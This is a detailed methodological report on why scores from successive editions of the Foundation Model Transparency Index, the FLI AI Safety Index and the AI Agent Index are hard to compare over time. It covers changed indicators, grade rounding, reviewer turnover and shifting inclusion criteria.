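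AI21 Labs also stopped reporting the computation, energy use and carbon emissions of training. In 2024 it had reported about 6 × 10^23 operations, 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours, and 2 to 300 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. The carbon range was too wide to be of much use, but the other two figures were informative. The company instead wrote that its computing suppliers had sustainability programs, and linked to pages from Google and Amazon. Stricter rules can hardly explain why it dropped the energy figure, since the 2025 rules let a company earn that point by naming the supplier that holds the information.

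Meta described the categories of harmful behavior it considered for Llama 2, such as criminal activity and unqualified medical advice. It published neither a similar list nor a technical report for Llama 4. It also stopped disclosing its training stages, their objectives and its instructions for creating data. Only about half of the 13 companies disclosed training stages and objectives in 2025, a smaller share than in earlier editions.

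OpenAI had explained in its GPT-4 documentation that it enforces its usage rules through automated detection, human reviewers, warnings, suspensions and bans. For o3, Wan and colleagues found little more than a statement that the model can refuse to call the image generator. Amazon had promised to notify customers of new model versions and give them time to switch. In 2025 it said it did not publish a versioning protocol for its Nova models, though its cloud service labels each model with its life-cycle stage.

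These examples cover 13 topics, but only nine indicators stayed the same, so at least four of the indicators involved must have changed. Wan and colleagues nevertheless introduce the examples as a comparison on unchanged indicators. The changes matter less here than they would for scores, because whether a document states the size of the training data does not depend on how the index words its question.

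The examples are good evidence that some companies stopped disclosing particular facts. They can't show how common this was, because they were selected to illustrate regress and the paper doesn't count gains on the same indicators. Disclosure improved elsewhere, with eight of the 13 companies disclosing how they protect their model weights from theft. Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of those disclosures.

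Yes-or-no scores can also miss losses of transparency, such as late publication. Stanford HAI reported that Google published the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. Two of the 2025 indicators, on capability and risk evaluations, require a company to publish its results when it releases the model. For most other facts, such as the size of the training data, a company can still earn the point by publishing months after release, if the team is still gathering evidence.

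### How to link editions

Linking either supplies the missing number x or makes it unnecessary. The makers of an index can link its results across years by keeping some questions permanently, scoring one year under both sets of rules, or rescoring old documents under the new rules.

**A frozen core.** The makers promise never to change a set of questions and revise the rest freely. The simplest link assumes that the whole index would have moved as the core did:

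linked score = full score in the earlier year + change in core score, with the core also scored out of 100

The core score is more precise when there are more cells, because one answer moves it by 100 / (companies × core questions) points. With nine companies and 30 core questions, for example ten from each of the FMTI's three domains, that is 0.37 points, about a fifth of the effect of one answer in the 54-cell comparison. A core adds no scoring work, but on a list of 100 questions it would leave 30 fewer places for new topics.

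A fixed core of questions can link scores across years only while it represents the rest of the index. A core chosen in 2023 would have missed IBM's disclosure of its costs. Scores on a question can also move in only one direction once every company, or no company, earns the point. In 2025, all 13 companies earned the points for a change log and terms of use, and none reported the overlap between its training data and its tests. Once companies know which questions are permanent, they may also concentrate on those and neglect the others. Publishing the core score as a separate series is therefore safer than using it to adjust the full score.

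**Scoring one year twice.** The team applies the old and new questionnaires to the same companies in the same year. The difference is a bridge between the two scales:

bridge = average under new rules − average under old rules

later score on the old scale = later score under new rules − bridge

For the 2025 FMTI, the team would have had to ask about the 91 old indicators it had changed or dropped as well as the 100 current ones, though many of the old and current indicators overlap. Companies would have had to do much of the extra work. They had four weeks to answer 100 questions, with extensions of up to two weeks, and one company that declined said its team was too busy. Bommasani and colleagues report that the share of invited companies willing to write reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, and a questionnaire nearly twice as long might have lowered it further.

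A bridge between the old and new scales works for averages but can fail badly for individual companies. If the new rules were eight points harder on average, adding eight points to IBM's 95 would give it 103 out of 100 on the old scale. A bridge from one year also becomes less reliable over time, because companies learn to answer the new questions and neglect the old ones.

The team could estimate x by scoring the nine returning companies' archived 2024 reports under the 2025 rules, with no extra work for the companies. Two scorers rating nine companies on all 100 indicators would make 1,800 judgments. The team made 2,600 judgments in July and August for the 2025 edition, so the rescoring would take about six weeks at the same pace. Most of the slow search for evidence would be unnecessary because the reports already exist. If the scorers also rescored the nine unchanged indicators, they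 would learn whether they had become stricter since 2024.

The main weakness is that companies wrote the 2024 reports to answer that year's questions. Nobody asked them then for an organization chart or the cost of their model, so a missing answer on either topic doesn't mean a company refused to disclose it. Scorers would still have to record a zero, which would make x too low and the companies' later record look too good. Company responses also raised scores by 9.7 points on average in 2025, and the 2024 reports never went through a similar exchange about the new questions, so x would be lower still.

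The team could limit this error by also scoring the 2025 documents under the old rules. That comparison would err in the opposite direction and make the fall look too large, because companies had no reason in 2025 to answer questions that the team had dropped. If unasked questions are the main source of error, the real change lies between the two results. An analyst can be fairly confident that disclosure declined if both results show a fall, but can't tell from the documents if one shows a fall and the other a rise.

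## Grades from an expert panel: the AI Safety Index

Unlike the FMTI, which has a written rule for every point, the AI Safety Index depends on the judgment of a small group of experts, so nobody can repeat the scoring without them. For half of the companies graded in both of the last two editions, the change in score was smaller than the change one stricter reviewer could have caused.

### From evidence to letter grade

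Staff at the Future of Life Institute choose the companies and indicators and collect the evidence. For the July 2026 edition, they used company documents, research papers, news reports and results from public safety tests. They also emailed a survey to the nine companies, and five answered. The staff sorted the evidence into grading sheets for six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks (a company's published rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models), existential safety (its plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds humans), governance, and information sharing.

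Volunteer reviewers give each company a letter grade in the domains that match their expertise. They weigh the indicators as they see fit rather than scoring each one separately. According to the Future of Life Institute, one reviewer in July 2025 gave extra weight to how companies treat and govern risk, reasoning that understanding a risk matters little if nobody has the power to act on it.

Each grading sheet includes a scale that describes performance in absolute terms, so that reviewers do not simply rank the companies against each other. In the first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), a company earned a C for risk assessment if it made a serious effort "with notable limitations". A B required "state-of-the-art" evaluation practices, so a company that repeats the same tests every year will fall short of a B once better tests exist.

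The institute converts the letters to numbers and averages twice:

domain score = average of the grades from the reviewers who graded that domain

overall score = average of the six domain scores

In the July 2025 index, Anthropic scored 2.5 for risk assessment, 2.8 for current harms, 2.15 for safety frameworks, 1.0 for existential safety, and 3.7 for both governance and information sharing. The average is 2.64, a C+. Each domain counts for a sixth of the total whether it has four indicators or ten, so a company can offset a D for existential safety with an A- for information sharing.

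The evidence cutoff applied only to the material the staff compiled, since the 2024 instructions allowed reviewers to use anything else they knew.

### Four editions

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers | Evidence cutoff | Top grade (Anthropic each time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 | November 27, 2024 | C (2.13) |
| July 2025 | 7 | 33 | 6 | June 24, 2025 | C+ (2.64) |
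| December 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 | November 8, 2025 | C+ (2.67) |
| July 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 | June 3, 2026 | C+ (2.66) |

These figures come from the institute's own reports, which contain a few inconsistencies. The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), gives 34 indicators for July 2025, but the full report lists 33. The text of the July 2026 report gives OpenAI a C+, but its scorecard gives a C, which is correct under the institute's grade boundaries.

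The indicators changed most between the first two editions. Judging by their titles, only about half of the 33 indicators from July 2025 have a close counterpart among the original 42. The Future of Life Institute kept 31 of those 33 in December 2025 and added four, then kept all 35 in July 2026 and added two more. It says this stability lets it track how each company's practices evolve, a reasonable claim for the last three editions but not for the first.

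The early changes had a large effect on the domain now called information sharing. In 2024 it covered lobbying, testimony to policymakers, leaders' statements on catastrophic risk, openness about safety tests and the company's FMTI result. The institute also deducted one grade step from companies that did not engage with its survey. By July 2025 the domain covered other things, such as whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model) and how it reports serious incidents. Anthropic's score in the domain rose from 1.63 to 3.7 and OpenAI's from 0.88 to 3.0. The overall average of the six companies in both editions rose by 0.32 points, about half of it because of this domain.

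Lobbying moved to the governance domain in July 2025 and back to information sharing in December 2025, under the name "policy engagement". Military use was a governance indicator in 2024, was absent from the next two editions, and returned in 2026 under current harms. A chart of one domain's grades over time would therefore mix different subjects.

The institute itself presented the change between the first two editions as a trend, announcing the second under the headline *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review* (Hardin, 2025). DeepMind's overall score had risen from 1.55 to 1.76, but OpenAI's had risen further, from 1.32 to 2.10. OpenAI still overtakes DeepMind when the information-sharing domain is excluded, and DeepMind's average across the other five domains fell from 1.64 to 1.51.

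### The July 2026 scores and their arrows

In the July 2026 scorecard, the institute printed each company's previous grade with an arrow if the grade had changed. The table in this section also gives the numerical scores from all four editions. The changes, and the averages elsewhere in this section, are this report's own calculations from the published scores.

| Company | Dec. 2024 | July 2025 | Dec. 2025 | July 2026 | Latest change | Arrow |
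|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 | None |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 | Down |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 | None |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 | Up |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | −0.24 | Down |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | −0.11 | None |
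| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 | Down |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 | Down |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (F) | – | New |

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped from 2.31 in December to 2.28, and a C+ requires 2.3. DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much and Alibaba Cloud's by almost four times as much, but neither has an arrow because neither crossed a grade boundary.

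If all seven reviewers had graded all six domains, OpenAI's score would be an average of 42 grades. Lowering one grade by one step, such as from B to B-, would reduce the overall score by 0.007. About four such changes would produce the whole fall.

The institute rounds down, so a company must reach the full value of a grade to receive it. Anthropic's scores of 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66 all earned a C+, although each is much closer to a B- (2.7). If the institute rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would have earned a B- in all three editions and OpenAI would have kept its C+. The institute's statement that no company scored above a C+ is correct, but it depends partly on rounding down.

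An F covers scores from 0 to just under 0.7, the widest range of any grade. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that companies including Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had earned some of the worst possible grades for existential safety. The scores behind the F grades in that domain ranged from 0 to 0.67 in July 2025, so a company could make real progress and still get an F. The July 2026 report gives only letter grades for the domains, so readers can no longer see such progress.

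The grading scale did not change, although the institute describes it in two ways. The web pages for December 2025 and July 2026 list A, B, C, D and F as worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), a two-page summary, and its July 2026 counterpart give the full scale, on which an A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7 and so on. Each of the four full reports, or its summary, uses the full scale. The list on the web pages is an abbreviation of it, since those pages also show plus and minus grades.

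In 2024, the Future of Life Institute told its reviewers that it would add a bonus for the two smaller companies, xAI and Zhipu AI, after averaging the grades. It then dropped the bonus for simplicity and said that this did not affect the ranking. Whether that is true depends on the size of the bonus, which is given as a third of a grade step in one passage and a third of a point in another. A third of a step, about 0.1, would have left the ranking unchanged, but a third of a point would have raised Zhipu AI from 1.11 to 1.44, above OpenAI's 1.32.

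### Separating the new questions from the old

The two indicators added in July 2026, on how companies respond to serious incidents and on military use, both belong to the current-harms domain. The other five domains kept the same indicators, so an analyst can leave out current harms and compare the rest.

OpenAI's published overall score fell by 0.03 between December and July, but its average score in the five domains whose questions did not change probably fell by more, because a higher grade in the changed domain, current harms, offset part of the decline. Multiplying the overall score by six gives a domain total of 13.86 in December and 13.68 in July. The current harms grade rose from C- (1.7 to 2.0) to C (2.0 to 2.3). Subtracting those ranges from the totals, dividing by five and allowing for rounding gives an average fall of between 0.02 and 0.17 points in the unchanged domains. The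 same calculation gives a fall of between 0 and 0.17 for both Anthropic and DeepMind.

Four of the eight returning companies received a higher grade for current harms than in December, and only Meta and DeepSeek received a lower one, even though the new indicators concern lawsuits, deaths and weapons. Companies may have done better on the older indicators in the domain, or reviewers may have given the new ones little weight. Readers cannot tell which from the published grades.

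The average of the eight returning companies fell from 1.56 to 1.39. Including Mistral, the newcomer, lowers the July average to 1.27 and accounts for about 0.12 of the 0.28-point fall in the overall average. The six companies present in all four editions averaged 1.25, 1.57, 1.74 and 1.63.

### Panel turnover

Eleven people have served on the panel. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell served in all four editions, and Jessica Newman in the first three.

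| Interval | Stayed | Left | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec. 2024 to July 2025 | 5 | Yoshua Bengio, Atoosa Kasirzadeh | Dylan Hadfield-Menell |
| July 2025 to Dec. 2025 | 6 | None | Sharon Li, Yi Zeng |
| Dec. 2025 to July 2026 | 6 | Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Jessica Newman | Robert Trager |

The panel is stable by most standards. The Future of Life Institute attributed the first two departures to Bengio's other commitments and a family emergency for Kasirzadeh. In July 2026 it welcomed Trager and called the panel largely unchanged, but readers have to compare the member lists to notice that two people had left.

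Even one replacement can matter. Suppose seven reviewers all give a company a C, worth 2.0, in every domain. One of them leaves, and the successor is a full grade harsher and gives a D, worth 1.0:

(6 × 2.0 + 1.0) / 7 = 1.86

The mean falls by 0.14 and the grade drops from C to C-, although the company has done nothing differently. That shift is larger than the latest change at Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind or Alibaba Cloud.

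Departures can have an even larger effect. If the two panelists who left after December 2025 had each graded one full grade higher than the six who stayed, their departure alone would have lowered every score by 0.25, before counting Trager's grades. There is no evidence that they graded higher, but nobody outside the institute can rule it out, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

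A domain grade can come from far fewer reviewers than the full panel. In 2024, at least four reviewers graded every domain. In July 2025, probably only two or three graded each one, judging by the scores. In five of the six domains, every score is a multiple of 0.05, which fits an average of two grades with one decimal place. In the existential-safety domain, scores such as 0.67 and 0.77 fit an average of three. If two reviewers graded a domain and one was replaced by someone who graded one point lower, the domain score would fall by half a point.

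Turnover among reviewers probably does not explain the largest changes. Meta's score rose by 0.22 after it published a more detailed safety framework and carried out more evaluations, whereas a uniformly harsher panel would have lowered every score. xAI's score was already so low that a new reviewer alone could hardly have caused its fall of 0.52. The reviewers also gave specific reasons for xAI's low grades, including reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexualized images of minors.

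DeepSeek's scores are harder to interpret. They rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47 within a year, while the institute kept recommending that the company publish a basic safety framework. In December 2025, the institute credited DeepSeek with work on technical standards and noted that its employees were speaking more openly about risk. In July 2026, it listed no progress. Part of the swing may come from how reviewers treat missing evidence. In the governance domain in 2026, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. The first view could lead to an F and the second to a D, a difference of one full point.

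### What the reviewers can see that a checklist cannot

A reviewer can judge the quality of a disclosure. Meta's whistleblowing policy is reasonable on paper and would earn the point on a yes-or-no indicator for having one, but the panel lowered Meta's grade because the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other ways. Reviewers also questioned how independent outside testers are when the developer pays them, as Google DeepMind and OpenAI do.

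Experts can also respond to developments that nobody anticipated when writing the indicators. By 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. An indicator of whether a company has a safety framework would not have changed, but one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

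The grades don't clearly reflect that criticism. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- between December 2025 and July 2026, and Meta's rose from D+ to C-. The Future of Life Institute describes the frameworks as more detailed than before but weak in enforcement, so reviewers may have given the added detail more weight than the lost commitments. Another panel could reasonably have given the lost commitments more weight. The written comments are more useful than the grade for learning whether companies have kept their promises.

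The institute concedes much of this. In July 2025 it warned that flexible weights could introduce inconsistencies and asked readers to treat the results as "one input among many". A year later it acknowledged "an inherent tension" between letting experts choose their own weights and keeping grades consistent. It also says that it cannot verify what companies report and must assume that official statements are true. It adds that it often cannot tell whether a company has poor practices or discloses too little about them.

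The material that reviewers read has also changed. In July 2025 the institute described its method as "rather Western-centric" and likely to lower the scores of Chinese companies. The grading sheets now explain Chinese law and how it shapes companies' behavior. In 2026 the staff added provisions from AI laws in California, New York and Illinois for reference. The institute says that these notes are context and do not set thresholds, but reviewers who have just read what the law requires may well be less impressed by a voluntary promise. These changes make each edition fairer but harder to compare with earlier ones.

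The institute could repair much of the series without giving up expert judgment. For the five unchanged domains, it could publish each edition's average grade from the six reviewers who served in both December 2025 and July 2026, provided that enough of them graded the same domains both times. New reviewers could also grade the previous edition's sheets, which are public, to show readers how strict they are.

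### A publisher that campaigns

The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on AI risk, and it says the index is meant to create "reputational pressure" on companies. Its newsletter *Wrapping up 2025* (2025) announced the third edition of the index alongside news of New York's AI safety law, a presidential order on state AI laws and the results of the institute's "Keep the Future Human" contest. When the July 2026 edition came out, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

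An organization with a message may look for evidence that supports it, and the institute chooses the indicators, the evidence and the reviewers. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company that opposes such a ban can lose credit for a policy disagreement, however carefully it tests its models. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

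The Future of Life Institute replies that independent experts assign the grades. It selected them for expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and for the first edition it favored academics over people from industry. It also publishes the evidence, so companies and critics can check whether the staff left something out. These safeguards work well against commercial ties but less well against a shared outlook among the reviewers. Revanur leads Encode, a youth organization that advocates AI regulation, and Krueger called the companies' lack of progress "scandalous" in a statement published with the July 2026 results. A panel of less alarmed experts might have graded more generously, though strong opinions do not make a reviewer wrong, and people who know the field well are likely to have them.

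A constant bias harms a data series less than a changing one. If the same reviewers are always half a grade too strict, every score is too low but the changes over time are still accurate. Four reviewers have served throughout, which helps keep any bias constant, whatever their views. The choice of indicators is a greater risk, because the institute can add a topic just as companies begin to do badly on it.

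The institute's publicity has claimed more than its scores supported at least once. The press release *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) described a "clear and growing divide" between the top three companies and the rest. Among the seven companies in both 2025 editions, however, the gap between the average of the top three and the average of the other four had narrowed from 1.35 to 1.25 points. The summary of the same edition said only that a divide "persists". The gap grew to 1.49 points in the next edition, mainly because xAI and DeepSeek scored much lower.

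## Catalogues of AI agents: what two editions of the AI Agent Index can show

The AI Agent Index does not award points or grades, so anyone who wants a number from it has to count cards, such as those that record a published safety test. Several of these counts changed sharply between the 2024 and 2025 editions. The 2025 edition also covered a different kind of system, which could explain much of the change.

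### The 2024 edition

Casper and colleagues gathered data for the 2024 edition of the AI Agent Index from August 2024 to January 2025, searching the web, academic papers, benchmark leaderboards and existing lists of agents. They included systems that, to a significant degree, pursued a goal, planned how to reach it, needed no exact instructions and affected the world with little human involvement. In practice, a system had to be clearly more autonomous than ChatGPT-4o, a chatbot that could converse and search the web. They left out bare language models and most toolkits for building agents, but made exceptions for a few systems that leading companies had announced but not yet released, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Project Mariner.

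Companies had built 49 of the 67 listed systems, and academic groups the other 18. Fifty specialized in writing software or operating a computer, and the rest included robot controllers and research assistants. Casper and colleagues found public documentation for 47 systems but internal safety evaluations for only five.

The first edition of the AI Agent Index avoids scorecards, partly because companies could improve their scores by disclosing selectively. It also advises anyone compiling a later catalogue to choose between breadth and depth, for example by including only systems with more agency or a larger effect on society. The 2025 edition follows that advice.

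### Entry tests and annotation in 2025

Staufer and colleagues used AI research tools to find 95 candidates, then applied ten tests in three groups.

| Group | Tests | Required |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Autonomy level L2 or higher; three or more uses of outside tools without help; power to change things on a computer and choose its tools; ability to handle vague instructions and new tasks | All four |
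| Impact | 10,000 Google searches or 20,000 GitHub stars (bookmarks from programmers); a developer worth at least $1 billion; a developer on one of several industry lists | Any one |
| Practicality | Open to the public; usable without engineering skills; suited to general tasks | All three |

Thirty products met the criteria for inclusion: 12 chat applications, 5 browser-based agents and 13 enterprise platforms that businesses use to build agents for their own work. Anthropic's Claude Code passed the general-purpose test because it can do many kinds of work by writing code, while GitHub Copilot failed because it is only for coding. The 30 products are a small part of the market. AIAgentsList.com, one of the directories the team consulted, lists more than 600 agents and related products.

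Seven of the authors filled in the cards. Each handled a category of fields for all 30 agents, so the same person could apply one standard to every product. This helps comparisons within an edition but makes comparisons between editions riskier, because replacing one annotator could shift every autonomy rating at once. Only three of the seven had co-written the 2024 edition.

A second annotator reviewed every entry, and the team resolved discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 fields (2.7%). FMTI scorers disagree four to five times as often, but they score separately before comparing answers. A reviewer who starts from a finished entry has less reason to disagree with it, so the low rate is weak evidence that two annotators working independently would have written the same thing.

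The annotators read public documents and tried demonstrations, but ran no experiments on how the agents behave. For enterprise platforms, they described the most capable agent a customer could readily set up. One new option can therefore change a platform's card even if few customers use it.

### What the 2025 edition found

Each card has eight fields on safety, evaluation and impact. Across all cards, 135 of these 240 fields were empty, compared with 92 of the other 1,110 fields. Enterprise platforms had the highest share of empty safety fields (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat applications (44%).

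Some of the 135 empty fields are not failures to disclose. One of the eight fields records known security incidents and vulnerabilities, and the annotators found some for only eight agents. For the other 22, an empty field is, if anything, a good sign. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, and its entries include a cyber-espionage campaign. Without the incidents field, the share of empty fields would fall only slightly, from 56% to about 54%.

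Four agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Testing only the underlying model can miss dangers that arise from an agent's tools, memory and planning. The 2025 methodology page of the AI Agent Index lists 13 agents at "frontier levels of autonomy", so nine of them had no such evaluation.

The count of four is uncertain. Elsewhere in their paper, Staufer and colleagues say that only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have their own safety reports. The evaluation entries on Claude Code's card cite the report for a model, Claude Opus 4.5, which has a section on the misuse of agents. The team's instructions exclude evaluations of a model alone unless the developer has put them in context, and a stricter annotator might not count the ones in this report. A later edition could then report a decline even if no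 company had withdrawn anything.

Staufer and colleagues also found that 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI. Twenty had a documented way for users to pause or stop them, but four agents that act autonomously did not.

### Autonomy levels as data

The scale from L1 to L5 describes the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. At L4, an agent asks the user for input only when it is blocked. At L5, the user cannot intervene. The simplest chat assistants operate at L1 to L3 and wait for a new instruction after each set of actions. Browser agents operate at L4 to L5. Enterprise platforms operate at L1 to L2 while a customer designs an agent, but the finished agent often runs at L3 to L5. For example, a change in a customer database can trigger a HubSpot agent when nobody is watching.

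Most cards give a range instead of a single autonomy level. Claude Code's runs from L1, when it only makes plans, to L4, when the user has turned on automatic approval. Plotting autonomy over time means choosing between the highest level and the default. The highest level rises whenever a company adds a more autonomous optional mode, even if few people use it. The default is closer to ordinary use, but the autonomy field does not record it separately.

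With only five browser agents, classifying one product differently can change a finding. Staufer and colleagues say that two of the five, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use, give users no way to get involved once a task begins. On the AI Agent Index website, however, they list Browser Use as an enterprise product, which would reduce the count of such browser agents to one in five.

The 2024 edition has nothing comparable. Kevin Feng, who co-wrote the 2025 edition, published the scale with two colleagues in June 2025, four months after the 2024 edition's paper came out. The 2024 compilers used agency only to decide which systems to include, so readers can tell that all 67 qualified but not by how much.

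IBM's watsonx shows that little can be inferred from a product's inclusion in or exclusion from the index. The 2024 edition excluded watsonx by name because it was not clearly more agentic than ChatGPT-4o. The 2025 edition includes watsonx Orchestrate and describes the agents built on it as often running at L3 to L5. IBM may have made its product more autonomous, or the two editions may have examined different parts of the watsonx range or applied different standards.

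Release dates in the 2025 edition cannot replace the missing ratings. ChatGPT came out in 2022, but its card describes the product as it was in late 2025, so a chart of autonomy by release date would show the 2022 product with features that OpenAI added later. The entry tests also exclude anything below L2, so the catalogue's autonomy levels would stay the same even if many simple assistants came onto the market.

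### Comparing the counts

Staufer and colleagues kept nine of the 2024 fields unchanged, derived 16 from old ones, added 16 new ones and deleted eight. That makes 41 fields, but each card has 45. The other four appear to be the figures for the inclusion criteria, such as search volume and company value.

Some topics do appear in both editions, and the published counts invite comparison.

| Number of systems with | 2024 edition (67) | 2025 edition (30) |
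|---|---|---|
| A safety policy or framework | 13 (19%) | 15 (50%) |
| Internal safety evaluations | 5 (7%) | 5 (17%) |
| Outside safety testing | 6 (9%) | 3 or 7 (10% or 23%) |
| Open code | 33 (49%) | 7 (23%) |
| A US developer | 45 (67%) | 21 (70%) |

Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, the share of systems with internal safety evaluations more than doubled, but the number of such systems stayed at five. The 2024 index had already noted that most of the formally tested systems came from a few large companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The 2025 inclusion criteria kept large companies' products and removed many of the others, so the percentage would have risen even if no developer had published anything more.

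The impact test also affects the figures for safety frameworks, because it favors companies that are likely to have one. One way to pass is to have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which companies promised to publish such frameworks. The definition of a safety framework changed as well, from a safety or responsibility policy of any kind to a framework for AI safety or trust.

Removing the academic systems accounts for about 15 points of the apparent 26-point fall in openness. In 2024, 16 of the 18 academic systems had public code, compared with 17 of the 49 company systems (35%). The other 11 points could come from the choice of companies, the changed definition (the 2025 count covers agents with an open framework) or companies becoming more secretive.

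The table gives two figures for outside testing in 2025, seven and three. Staufer and colleagues found no information on outside testing for 23 of the 30 agents, which leaves seven, but they describe testing as documented for only three. Claude Code is not one of the three, although its card cites an outside test of how well the model resists attacks while using tools. Whoever compiles the next edition will have to decide which count to continue.

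### One product with two cards

Neither paper gives the number of systems that the two editions share. Salesforce's Agentforce, a service for building business agents, has a card in both. Claude Code could not have had a card in the 2024 edition, because Anthropic released it in February 2025. ChatGPT was the standard that systems had to exceed. Project Mariner was in the 2024 edition and among the 95 candidates for 2025, but not among the final 30.

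Matching the two public datasets also requires rules for near matches. The 2024 edition has a card for *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, a model with computer tools, while the 2025 edition covers the products Claude and Claude Code. The 2024 card *AutoWebGLM* describes a web-browsing agent from Tsinghua University and its partners. The 2025 card *AutoGLM* describes a different system, from Z.ai, that also operates phones.

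The two Agentforce cards show that comparing editions can mislead even when the sample stays the same. According to the AI Agent Index's 2024 card, *Agentforce Agents*, Salesforce had tested its agents with more than 8,000 hostile inputs and hired outside companies to simulate attacks. On the 2025 card, *Agentforce*, the entry for outside testing is "None found". This change would be a loss of transparency only if Salesforce had taken the information down. The new annotators may instead have missed it or thought it too thin to count.

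The two cards also differ on benchmark results because the rules changed. The 2024 card mentions that a model behind Agentforce had briefly led a public leaderboard, while the 2025 card includes none. The 2025 team told its annotators to describe the agent and disregard tests of the model alone.

The models also seem to have changed. The 2024 edition listed Salesforce's own models, while the 2025 edition listed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But the 2024 card also quotes Salesforce's assurance that customers could safely use any language model with the service, so some of the change may come from which statement the annotator chose to record.

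The meaning of "None" also changed. In 2024 the compilers wrote "None" or "Unknown" when they had no information. In 2025 "None" meant that something definitely did not exist, and "None found" meant that a search had turned up nothing. The 2024 Agentforce card has "None" for the developer's own safety evaluations, and software that applied the 2025 definition would wrongly record that Salesforce had done none.

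### What researchers can reconstruct

Release dates are the easiest data to recover, because companies date their announcements and rarely hide them. The researcher only has to choose a definition of release and apply it to every product. Salesforce (2024) announced Agentforce on September 12, the date on the 2025 card. The 2024 card lists October 14, when the product became available, and Salesforce announced general availability on October 29. A quarterly chart could therefore place the launch in the third or fourth quarter, depending on the definition.

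Even with consistent dates, a catalogue does not show how fast companies launch agents, because it includes only products that survived until its cutoff. Suppose companies launch 20 agents every year and half of the existing ones disappear each following year. A catalogue compiled at the end of the third year would contain five agents from the first year, ten from the second and 20 from the third. Launches would seem to double every year, although they stayed at 20.

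Casper and colleagues reported that about half of the systems they catalogued had appeared in the second half of 2024, and called this a steadily increasing rate. The Center for AI Policy's *New Analysis of AI Agents Highlights a Serious Lack of Safety Oversight* (2025) described the same edition's findings as an "exponential rise in the number and capabilities of agents". The number of agents on the market probably did grow quickly, but a single catalogue cannot show the rate, and the 2024 edition did not measure growth in capabilities.

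The 2025 team archived every web source linked from its cards, and the 2024 team linked to archived copies of most web pages it cited, so researchers can recover that documentation later. They could use the 2024 links to check whether Salesforce's account of its outside testing was still online at the end of 2025. An empty field is harder to check because the annotator had no page to archive. To repeat the search, a later researcher would need a saved copy of the company's whole website.

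Researchers mostly cannot check how an agent was set up in the past, because a company can change what its agent does without asking, and users of a hosted product cannot go back to last year's version. The 2025 annotators created accounts and explored interfaces where they could, but their notes may be the only record of what they saw. The seven agents with an open framework are a partial exception, since a researcher could install an old version if the model it depended on is still available.

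The 2024 cards may support some rough autonomy ratings, since they describe each system's tools, interface and guardrails. According to Agentforce's 2024 card, customers could specify when an agent should hand a task to a person, which fits the L3 to L4 rating it received in 2025. But the 2024 cards had no field for which actions need the user's approval, and much of the difference between the upper levels depends on that.

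### Entry tests that move with the market

The sample will change even if the compilers reuse the 2025 inclusion criteria. A start-up valued at $900 million could enter the next edition with the same product and documentation after a funding round raises its valuation.

The effect on the results could be large. Four of the 30 agents, or 13%, had safety evaluations of their own. That share would fall to 10% if rising valuations admitted ten more products without such evaluations, and rise to 20% if a market slump removed ten of the current products without them. Small developers are the most likely to enter or leave the index this way, because a company like Google passes the impact test several times over.

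The tests for public interest can also mismeasure it. The team estimated search volume from the five most popular search terms for each product, so a rebranding can lower the figure. Search volume can also understate interest in an agent inside a larger product, because people may never search for it by name. GitHub stars mostly accumulate, so an open-source project can keep passing the test after interest in it has faded.

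One of the industry lists is the 2024 edition of the FMTI, which included only companies that had agreed to take part. A company's willingness to answer one index's questions could therefore help its product enter another. This probably changed few entries, because many of those companies are worth over $1 billion.

The agency tests will become easier to pass as the technology improves. Using a tool three times without help was a reasonable minimum in 2025, but if nearly every assistant can do that, the compilers will have to accept a much longer list or raise the minimum. They could keep tracking the original 30 products for as long as those products exist, and report newcomers separately.

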